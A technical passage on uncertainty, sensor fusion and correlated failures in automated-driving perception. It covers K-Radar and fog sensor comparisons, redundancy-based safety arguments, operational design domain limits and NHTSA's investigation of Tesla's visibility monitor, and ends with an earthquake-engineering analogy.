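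Similarly, the thermal camera from the example can increase the uncertainty about a particular road scene even though it reduces uncertainty on average. Suppose an ordinary camera image makes the chance of a pedestrian 2 percent, which is an entropy of 0.14 bits. In about 12 percent of such cases, the thermal camera reports a pedestrian, which raises the probability to 16 percent and the entropy to 0.62 bits. In the rest it reports nobody, and the entropy falls to 0.02 bits. The average is 0.09 bits, which is lower than the original 0.14. The thermal camera is most needed in the cases where it increases the uncertainty, because confidence based on the first image alone was misplaced or at least premature.

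### More data or another kind of input

Hoarau and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure for deciding whether to collect more training data or another kind of input, which they call a modality. The procedure starts with the cheapest modality and uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, usually 95 percent in their tests. If the set contains only one answer, the procedure accepts it. Otherwise, it estimates both kinds of uncertainty. If the epistemic part is at least as large as the aleatoric part, it adds labelled training examples that resemble the difficult case. If the aleatoric part is larger, it measures the next modality. It repeats these steps until one answer remains, and gives no answer if it runs out of modalities first.

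One test sorted insects from the BIOSCAN-5M dataset into ten classes. A model that used photographs and the place of collection classified 59.0 percent of the insects correctly after 20,000 training examples, while a model that used DNA reached 84.5 percent after only 1,000. The procedure accepted 327 of 4,000 answers from the first model and 2,353 from the second. The comparison shows how much a better input can improve results, but it does not measure $I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1)$, because DNA seems to have replaced the photographs rather than supplemented them.

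Another test used MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to distinguish eight diseases. The model first received basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, then laboratory results as well, and finally microbiological cultures. For four of the diseases, the table shows the share of patients with that disease whom the model identified.

| Disease | Basic record | With laboratory tests | With cultures as well |
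|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver | 1% | 59% | 62% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidemia | 77% | 66% | 67% |

Cultures are decisive for *E. coli* and nearly irrelevant to cirrhosis, so the value of an input depends on the question. The decline for hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) seems to contradict the identity, since extra inputs should never do harm. A likely explanation is that the model with only the basic record predicted hyperlipidemia very often, so it found most of those patients and hardly any with cirrhosis. Once the tests allowed it to recognise other diseases, it would have predicted hyperlipidemia less often.

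The procedure suits a doctor, who can order a blood test for one patient. A car cannot add a thermal camera during a drive, so its designers would have to apply the procedure to recorded scenes and choose the sensors for every car in advance. The procedure also depends on comparing two estimates, which Hoarau and colleagues assume are on the same scale and equally important. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, such estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, so it is doubtful that an engineer could rely on them to choose a remedy.

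### Sensor comparisons in fog, snow and darkness

Direct measurements are a better basis for that decision. K-Radar, a dataset of about 35,000 frames, contains camera, lidar and radar recordings of the same scenes in different weather. Leitgeb and colleagues compiled AP scores for car detection by detectors that use different sensors. The table shows the detector with the highest overall score for each sensor combination.

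| Sensors (detector) | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (TED-S) | 74.3 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 68.7 | 44.9 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 67.6 |

Lidar performs much better than radar in normal weather but much worse in fog and heavy snow. Infineon, a chip manufacturer with an interest in radar, supported the work and employs at least one of the authors. The detectors also use different networks as well as different sensors. Still, the 40-point gap in fog is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

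Comparing one weather column with another is riskier. The radar detector scores higher in fog than in normal weather, even though fog does not improve radar. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenes, which vary in the number and distance of labelled objects.

Yang and Bos found that all five lidar detectors became more accurate as snowfall increased. Filtering out the falling snow did not change the trend. Cars in heavy snow returned more lidar points, perhaps because settled snow made them larger and less mirror-like, although Yang and Bos have not yet confirmed this. Whether the detectors found a car depended mostly on its distance and the number of points on it, and snowfall intensity had almost no influence of its own. A hazard analysis with a single line for "snow" could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the risk. The result may not apply to pedestrians,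 who probably collect less snow than cars.

The figures for cars are also a poor guide to how well radar detects pedestrians. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained their radar network on four kinds of road user, it scored 56.8 for cars and 5.4 for pedestrians. Even in fog, it scored only 15.4 for pedestrians, so as it stands it would not have helped much in detecting the pedestrian in the fog. They give three main reasons for the low scores: people reflect radar weakly, artefacts from larger objects hide them, and the dataset contains few of them. Better training data could fix only the last of these.

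Palladin and colleagues report pedestrian detection results by distance on an older dataset, Seeing Through Fog, from 2020. For pedestrians 50 to 80 m away, a detector with a single colour camera scored 9.8 by day and 2.1 at night. A lidar detector scored 19.3 by day and 14.6 at night, and a gated-camera detector scored 14.1 and 15.0. The colour-camera detector dates from 2019, and the scores require locating a person in three dimensions, which is hard from a single image. Even so, its score fell much more steeply at night than those of the other two, whose sensors supply their own light.

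The most useful part of the study varies the sensors within a single design. Adding a gated camera to a colour camera, lidar and radar raised the score at 50 to 80 m by 0.6 points in daylight and by 5.9 at night. At night, adding radar to a colour camera and lidar raised the score by 0.2 points, but by 4.5 if the car also had a gated camera. We would expect this pattern from $I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1)$, in which the value of a sensor depends on the sensors already present and on the domain, although AP is not entropy and the scores also depend on the networks used.

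With all four sensors, the final version scored 34.3 for pedestrians at 50 to 80 m in fog, about twice the 17.1 of the best detector using only a colour camera and lidar. Within 30 m, the scores were closer, at 83.2 and 79.3. In this dataset, the extra sensors mainly allowed earlier detection. None of these experiments includes a thermal camera, so they don't show how realistic the 10 percent error rate in the worked example is. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for children and other short pedestrians, describes strong contrast between people and background at night and in poor weather, but notes that thermal images lack colour and texture and that thermal datasets are smaller and less diverse.

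Adding a sensor can also make a real detector worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to each of two detectors that use lidar and radar, then sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather had covered. When the view was clear, the camera raised the detectors' scores from 77.0 to 81.5 and from 68.8 to 69.8. When snow, rain or fog covered the entire image, the camera lowered their scores from 59.0 to 55.6 and from 38.8 to 25.4.

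An ideal predictor would have ignored the useless image and lost nothing, so the drop comes from imperfect learning. Park and colleagues largely eliminated the drop by training the network to estimate how reliable each part of the image is and to suppress the unreliable parts. The two detectors then scored 59.0 and 38.4 with the camera completely covered, about the same as without a camera.

### Cameras alone or a mixed suite

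Tesla's move to cameras alone is the best-known case of a manufacturer doing without the extra sensors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding radar or lidar makes a car less safe, because the sensors sometimes conflict and the software then has to choose which one to use. The results with the covered camera lend this argument some support, since the detectors in that experiment relied on a sensor they should have ignored, although that sensor was the camera.

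The argument does not show that a single sensor is more reliable. In the worked example, the sensors disagree in 26 percent of the scenes. Removing the thermal camera ends the disagreement but doubles the Bayes error and leaves the car unable to identify the doubtful scenes. Disagreement is useful if the software can respond to it, for instance by slowing the car. The loss that Park and colleagues measured came from a flaw in the training, and they eliminated most of that loss without removing a sensor.

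The economic case for cameras is stronger. *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025) observes that cost pushes developers towards suites built around cameras, which it describes as especially vulnerable at night. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) adds that engineers also have to calibrate the sensors together. A small calibration error assigns a radar or lidar point to the wrong part of the image. When Park and colleagues made one of their detectors tolerate such errors, its score rose from 80.2 to 82.0. Additional sensors also take computing time. Adding the camera slowed that detector from 5.4 to 4.3 frames per second and their other detector from 9.8 to 7.0.

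The argument for mixed sensor suites is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Palladin and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, call the fusion of several sensors "an essential capability for autonomous robots". But they warn that fusion needs special care to outperform a camera alone when sensors fail, and that simply adding sensors does not give the best results. Their own detector, SAMFusion, provides an example. Park and colleagues rebuilt it for the K-Radar dataset, which has no gated camera, and it scored 56.7 overall with camera, lidar and radar, while a different detector that used only lidar and radar scored 77.5.

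The results from fog and darkness favour mixed sensor suites for a car that drives on foggy nights. Their advantage is less obvious if the car drives only in clear daylight. By day, the gated camera added almost nothing, but adding radar to a colour camera and lidar still raised the score for distant pedestrians by 6.5 points. Whether such a gain justifies the cost depends on how fast the car drives and how early it has to detect someone.

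## Redundant sensors and shared causes of failure

The worked example with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera assumes that the cameras' errors are independent. Under that assumption, a car that slows down whenever either camera reports a pedestrian misses only 2 percent of pedestrians. In practice, fog can make both cameras miss the same person.

The effect of shared errors depends on how the car uses the extra sensor. The car can average several noisy measurements of one quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, or rely on one sensor when another has missed the pedestrian.

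### Averaging noisy measurements

Suppose $n$ sensors measure the distance to a pedestrian. Each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error, if the sensor has no constant bias), and the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. We can treat each error as the sum of a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$, which is the same for every sensor, and an individual part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by $n$:

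$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, averaging three sensors leaves 53 percent of the variance of a single sensor, averaging ten leaves 37 percent, and adding more can't reduce it below 30 percent. Three independent sensors would leave 33 percent, which is almost as good as an unlimited number of correlated ones. If a single sensor is typically wrong by 2 m, averaging three correlated sensors reduces the error to about 1.5 m, and adding more can't reduce it below about 1.1 m.

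The floor, $r\sigma^2$, is the irreducible part of the noise for this kind of sensor. Adding more sensors of the same kind does not lower it, but adding a sensor whose errors have other causes can. The same limit applies to averaging frames from one camera. Averaging nine frames reduces the random error in each pixel to a third only if the error varies independently from frame to frame. A raindrop that stays in the same place on the lens appears in all nine frames, so averaging does not remove it.

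### When both sensors miss

Averaging does not help if one sensor detects a pedestrian at 40 m and the other detects nobody. The car needs at least one sensor to detect her, so the important figure is how often both miss.

Suppose each of two sensors misses 1 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 percent of encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that makes both fail at once. This cause occurs in 0.1 percent of encounters, and each sensor independently misses about another 0.9 percent. The probability that both miss is then

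$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or 0.11 percent, nearly eleven times the figure for independent sensors.

The shared cause now accounts for over 90 percent of the joint misses, so improving each sensor separately barely reduces them. Halving the independent misses of both sensors reduces the joint misses only from 0.108 to 0.102 percent of encounters. Adding a third sensor that is vulnerable to the same cause reduces them to 0.100 percent, whereas three fully independent sensors would all miss in 0.0001 percent.

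A shared cause can make joint failures much more common even if it blinds each sensor only some of the time. Suppose one encounter in 50 happens in fog, and each sensor misses 40 percent of pedestrians in fog and 0.2 percent in clear air. Each sensor's average miss rate is again about 1 percent. Even if the two sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss in 16 percent of the foggy encounters, which is 0.32 percent of all encounters. Multiplying the two average miss rates would underestimate the rate at which both miss by a factor of about 32.

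*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) therefore treats the driving scenario as a common cause. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Each sensor's performance is estimated separately for each hazardous scenario. For example, a stationary obstacle may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one. A shared cause can also affect both perception and other parts of the car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

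A fault tree that puts "camera misses" and "radar misses" on separate branches and multiplies their probabilities leaves out the fog that affects both. Werling and colleagues recommend using a Bayesian network instead, a diagram of causes and effects that gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer built one for lidar in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023). In it, weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect how often the lidar misses an object. Experts drew the links, and the probabilities came from about 20,000 recorded examples. The network covers only lidar, but engineers could add a second type of sensor by connecting its misses to the same weather.

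### Rules for combining sensors

The effect of joint misses depends on the rule the car uses to combine its sensors. The table continues the example and adds the assumptions that each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of empty scenes and that these false alarms are independent. In the row with three sensors, the shared cause affects all three.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, a tenth shared | False alarms |
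|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either of two detects someone | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both detect someone | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| Brake if at least two of three detect someone | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Braking if either sensor detects a pedestrian greatly reduces misses but nearly doubles false alarms. Braking only if both do has the opposite effect. A shared cause of failure slightly reduces misses under this stricter rule, because the two sensors more often miss the same pedestrian. A car with three sensors can keep both kinds of error low, but the shared cause still makes it miss about four times as many pedestrians as it would with independent sensors.

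Werling and colleagues illustrate the two-of-three rule with a camera, a lidar and a radar. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. After allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate miss probabilities of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent. Because the sensors work on different principles, the researchers assume "in this first analysis" that their misses are independent, and calculate that the car would fail to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole system to demonstrate the same figure would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

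The saving depends on the assumption being correct. If some condition blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail to brake ten times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including that condition.

### What sensors can have in common

Different shared causes need different remedies.

| Shared cause | Example | Diversity that removes it |
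|---|---|---|
| Same physics | Two cameras lose contrast in the same fog | A sensor that works on another physical principle |
| Same mounting place | Mud covers two sensors side by side, or a van blocks the view of both | Sensors mounted far apart |
| Same weather | Wet snow sticks to the covers of a camera and a radar | Different physics and positions, but only in part |
| Same training data or labels | Two networks have never seen a wheelchair user | Separately collected data and separate labelling |
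| Same software or calibration | A delay or a wrong alignment affects every sensor's data | Separate processing, with checks on timing and alignment |

Each form of sensor diversity leaves other shared causes of failure in place. A radar next to a camera can detect a car through fog, but a parked van may hide a pedestrian from both. Networks trained on data from physically different sensors can also share labeling errors. If annotators mark pedestrians in lidar scans by looking at camera images of the same scene, they will leave out anyone the camera did not show, and the lidar network will learn to ignore such people.

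Software and calibration faults are easy to overlook because they can affect sensors that have nothing physical in common. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that sensor failures can reasonably be assumed independent in some isolated conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera but a radar still measures distance. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy on its own.

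*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) includes an example of a shared cause of failure in a model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The paper extends SysML v2, a standard language for describing a system's parts and behaviour, so that engineers can record where an uncertainty comes from and whether they can reduce it. In the example, an obstruction may block the radar, so the decision software receives no signal and the car may not slow down. Zhang and colleagues classify this uncertainty as "partially reducible". Redundant sensors would reduce it, but obstructions could block all of them at once.

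They also classify it as epistemic, because it comes from incomplete knowledge of the radar's condition. But for a system that depends on the blocked radar, the uncertainty about whether a car is ahead is noise. The common-cause calculation quantifies "partially". A second sensor reduces the misses from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, and adding more sensors with the same weakness cannot reduce them below 0.1 percent.

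### How strongly errors are correlated

The assumption that a tenth of the misses are shared was only for illustration. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often neural networks fail on the same images. Two networks trained to recognise handwritten letters from the same images had an error correlation of 0.71. Giving them different architectures or different starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate sets of images reduced the correlation to about 0.58. For small colour photographs of animals and machines, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training images and about 0.65 with separate sets.

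These are strong correlations. The letter networks were wrong on about 9 percent of images. With a correlation of 0.71, when one network misclassifies a letter, the other also misclassifies it about 74 percent of the time. In a test with five separately trained networks, all five failed on about 4 percent of the letters. With independent errors, this would have happened on about six letters in a million.

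Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Two ideal predictors that receive the same image make the same best guess, so they make the same errors. A second network with the same input can therefore catch failures caused by gaps in what the first network learned, but not failures caused by noise in the input. The experiments don't show how much of the correlation comes from ambiguous images, because even the separate training sets came from the same collection and may have had the same gaps.

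Different inputs reduced the correlation much further. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.24. This is only roughly comparable with the result for letters, because the task was different and the individual networks were right only 70 to 82 percent of the time. All five still failed together on about 3 percent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent.

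They also tried to train networks to be independent by penalising one for repeating another's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation between two letter networks to about 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 percent. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 percent to about 72 percent, so the added independence was not much use.

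Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than two views of a digit do. Comparable measurements for real automotive sensors are hard to find. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming that separately trained networks fail independently.

### Safety arguments based on independence

Some developers have nevertheless built their safety case on independent sensors. Weast (2020) made this argument for the chip manufacturer Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. He proposes two separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the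 same hour is one in 100 million. His target is one failure in 10 million hours, and he estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour failure rate for one channel within a few months.

Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, develops its vehicles on this principle. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate fleets of development cars, one for each channel. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. According to *True Redundancy*, the design needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, instead of the hundreds of millions that a system with early sensor fusion would need.

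Separate channels remove some shared causes of failure. Mud on a camera lens leaves the radar and lidar working, and a flaw in the camera network cannot corrupt the other channel's output. But both channels are exposed to the same weather and the same pedestrians, which can cause them to fail together even if their software is different.

The calculation is also very sensitive to small correlations. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two channels each fail with a small probability $p$ and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, both fail with a probability of about

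$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2.$$

If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, which is Weast's figure, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures means that they fail together about once in 100,000 hours, only twice as good as his human driver. A correlation of 0.01 gives about one joint failure in a million hours, still ten times his target rate. Meeting the target requires a correlation below about 0.0009. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

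They make a further objection to using redundancy to reduce testing. By their most favourable estimate, directly proving that a car's perception is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to at least 15 billion. Testing whether the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller number would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. They criticise the general strategy and do not examine Mobileye's design. Their argument does not rule out other evidence of independence, such as a physical analysis of what could make both channels fail.

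*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues that a developer should show that the system is safe even if overestimation errors tend to occur together, unless there are strong arguments that they don't. It would be difficult to argue that a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel fail independently when the car encounters a pedestrian in fog at night. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, which would leave the car dependent on radar, and radar detects pedestrians poorly.

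## Narrowing the operational design domain

If fog weakens several kinds of sensor at once, the operator can keep the car out of fog. ISO 21448 includes such restrictions among its measures. A restriction can make uninformative images rarer and can also change how likely a given image is to contain a pedestrian.

### Two effects of a narrower domain

The average noise $A(S, D)$ for sensor suite $S$ and domain $D$ is the uncertainty that remains after each input is observed, weighted by that input's share of the frames. Narrowing the domain can change either the shares or the remaining uncertainty.

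Keeping the car off the road on foggy nights changes only how much of its driving takes place in each condition. If fog forms during a drive, the car is no better at detecting a pedestrian in it than it was before the restriction.

Restricting the car to a fenced motorway also changes the uncertainty that remains after a given image. Suppose the camera records a vague upright shape. Such a shape appears in 60 percent of the frames that contain a pedestrian and in 2 percent of those that don't, because posts and patches of haze can look similar. In a town centre where one frame in 50 contains a pedestrian, the probability that the shape comes from a frame with a pedestrian is

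$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.38.$$

On a motorway where one frame in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.003. The entropy falls from 0.96 to 0.03 bits, although the pixels are identical. Knowing that the car is on a motorway works like an extra input, and a car that drives everywhere could get the same benefit from a map that gives the road type. Narrowing the domain can also increase uncertainty. A car restricted to town centres would be less certain about such shapes than one that mostly drives on motorways.

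The second effect is dangerous if the assumption behind it fails. With the earlier losses of 100 units for a missed pedestrian and 1 unit for a needless slowdown, driving on past the vague shape on the motorway has an expected loss of 0.3 units and slowing down has an expected loss of about 1 unit, so the car drives on. If a driver has broken down and climbed out, or the fence has a gap near a village, and a person is as likely at that spot as in the town centre, the expected loss of driving on rises to 38 units. But the car still calculates a 0.3 percent probability of a pedestrian and drives on. An unexpected bank of fog may be visible in the image, but a hole in the fence a kilometre back is not.

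Engineers who rely on the fence therefore have to treat it as part of the safety system. Someone must inspect it, and the car should treat a vehicle on the hard shoulder as a sign that people may be on foot nearby. Alternatively, they can let the car calculate as if it were in town. It would then slow down for every vague upright shape, including in 2 percent of the frames without a pedestrian.

### What excluding fog achieves

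Suppose a car spends 90 percent of its time in clear air, where it misses 1 percent of pedestrians, and 10 percent in fog, where it misses 20 percent. If it encounters pedestrians equally often in both, it misses

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

of them overall. Fog accounts for a tenth of the driving and more than two thirds of the misses. Excluding all of the fog would reduce the miss rate to 1 percent.

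To exclude fog, the car needs a monitor that recognises it, and the monitor will sometimes fail. If it overlooks a tenth of the fog, 91 of every 100 original hours of driving remain, 90 in clear air and one in fog. The miss rate is then

$$\frac{90 \times 1\% + 1 \times 20\%}{91} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The table gives the results for monitors of different quality, assuming that none of them mistakes clear air for fog.

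| Fog that the monitor overlooks | Service time lost | Pedestrians missed | Share of misses in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no exclusion) | 0% | 2.9% | 69% |
| Half | 5% | 2.0% | 53% |
| A tenth | 9% | 1.2% | 18% |
| None | 10% | 1.0% | 0% |

Even a mediocre monitor removes much of the risk, which is a good argument for restricting the domain. With the monitor that fails to detect a tenth of the fog, 18 percent of the misses still occur in fog, which is officially outside the car's domain. The fault tree lists the cause of those misses as "the monitor did not recognise the fog", so the hazard analysis has to cover the monitor as carefully as the pedestrian detector.

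Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, but it will then stop the car in clear air more often. If it wrongly excludes 5 percent of clear driving and still fails to detect a tenth of the fog, the miss rate stays at about 1.2 percent and the lost service time rises from 9 to 13.5 percent. Testing the monitor takes many foggy drives. A monitor that fails to detect fog on one drive in ten has a 4 percent chance of passing 30 foggy test drives without an error.

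### Enforcing the limit

"No fog" is too vague for a car to check, so engineers have to define the domain by measurable attributes, such as a visibility of at least 200 m, a minimum brightness or a list of permitted roads. A map and satellite positioning are usually enough to tell whether the car is on a permitted road. Weather is harder to check, because visibility can differ within a few hundred metres and the nearest weather station may be in clear air.

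Speed is the attribute that engineers control most directly. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is moderate braking, it needs about 105 m from 100 km/h. If fog reduces the distance at which the car reliably detects pedestrians to 40 m, it can drive at no more than about 56 km/h. Slowing down doesn't make the image of a pedestrian at 100 m any clearer, but the car no longer needs to detect anyone at that distance. A domain can therefore allow fog at low speed and exclude it at high speed.

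California's Department of Motor Vehicles combined several such limits in September 2021, when it authorised the robotaxi company Cruise to deploy driverless cars commercially. Cruise could operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in conditions no worse than light rain and light fog. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 31 m to stop under the assumptions above. The company still had to decide how its cars would tell light fog from heavy fog.

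A car also needs a plan for leaving its domain mid-drive. It can first slow down and increase its distance from the vehicle ahead. If conditions get worse, it can hand control to a human driver or, without one, bring itself to a safe stop. Each of these steps takes time. If a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h will travel 278 m first, and a camera at night may not detect a bank of fog that far ahead. Stopping is also dangerous, since a stationary car in a foggy motorway lane may be hit from behind. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the car at the depot when fog is forecast, though wrong forecasts will also keep it there on some clear nights.

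The limit also needs a margin, or a car will switch back and forth between normal and degraded operation when conditions are near the limit. For example, the car could leave normal operation when visibility falls below 200 m and resume it only when visibility exceeds 300 m.

### When a blinded camera has to detect its own blindness

If the car has only cameras, the monitor has to use the same images as the pedestrian detector. This is circular because the evidence that fog has impaired the cameras must come from those same cameras.

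The circle is not always a serious problem, because the monitor only has to recognise that there is haze, which is easier than finding a faint outline in it. Thick fog in the headlight beam fills the image with a glow that a network can learn to recognise. Thin fog on an unlit road is more difficult. With nothing ahead to reflect the headlights, the distant part of the image may be almost black in both clear air and thin fog, and if the two images are the same, the monitor also has a nonzero Bayes error.

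Sharing a camera also makes the monitor and the detector likely to fail together. The calculation above assumed that the overlooked fog was no worse than the rest. If the monitor overlooks only thin fog, in which the detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 1.04 percent. If it overlooks the fog where the image is poorest, in which the detector misses 60 percent, the overall rate is 1.65 percent. The monitor overlooks a tenth of the fog in both cases, so the share of fog it overlooks is not enough to judge it by.

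An independent source of information avoids this circularity. The car could carry an instrument that measures how much light the air scatters, or receive visibility reports from the roadside and other vehicles. It could also compare the camera image with a map. If the map shows a reflective sign 80 m ahead and the camera doesn't detect it, either the visibility is below 80 m or something is blocking the view.

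The map comparison works best if the car drives normally only when there is positive evidence that its camera can see far enough. A monitor that looks for signs of fog allows normal driving whenever it finds none, even if the image contains too little to judge. If the monitor instead requires a recent detection of a known object at a sufficient distance, the car slows down when the image is empty, including when the camera is blinded. It also slows down needlessly on stretches of road with no signs or markings.

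### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only system is mainly about such a monitor. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, based on four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then, the estimated number of vehicles had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The agency had counted nine crashes and planned to analyse six other recent incidents that might be related.

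In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the detector therefore failed on the same occasions, as one would expect if they depend on the same cameras. But the agency started from crashes, so these cases don't show how often the monitor works. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

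Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Preprocessing is part of the sensor suite, so photon-counting could reduce noise if the camera chip records differences that the usual image processing discards, but it could not recover light that fog keeps from reaching the lens.

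NHTSA's letter of July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, several of which concern how the system leaves its domain. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With these figures, an engineer could calculate whether a car can stop, or a driver take over, within the distance at which the system still detects objects.

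Tesla also has to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. That list may be hard to compile from the system's own records, since the monitor produces no alert for a condition it fails to detect.

Some of the requests concern the tradeoff between missed fog and needless warnings. NHTSA asks for counts of correct and incorrect detections by two versions of the monitor, and for any loss of detection caused by Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its audible chime. The alert's design matters because the monitor can recognise fog in time and still fail as a safety measure if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

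The letter quotes public statements that suggest a very wide domain. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Without a weather limit, safety in fog depends on the monitor and a supervising driver. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had become less able to detect hazards. The agency also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

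Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way. Investigators have not confirmed that "Full Self-Driving" was active in that crash, and nobody has established that poor visibility caused it. The alleged defect in the monitor has also not been proven.

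### A precedent from earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have measured how much apparent randomness disappears when a model covers one place instead of many. A ground-motion model predicts how strongly the ground will shake, given the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the soil type. Few regions have enough recordings for their own model. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* that modellers have traditionally pooled data from similar regions around the world and made the ergodic assumption, which is that the same average and scatter apply at every location.

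The layers of soil and rock under a site amplify shaking in much the same way in every earthquake. A pooled model cannot represent this local effect, so it counts the differences between sites as random. Its variance has two parts,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}} = \sigma^2_{\text{site}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}},$$

and a model for a single site leaves only the second as aleatory. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn (2021), in *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California*, report that accounting for the site reduces the aleatory variance by about 30 percent. Models that also account for where the earthquake starts and the path its waves take reduce it by 60 to 70 percent.

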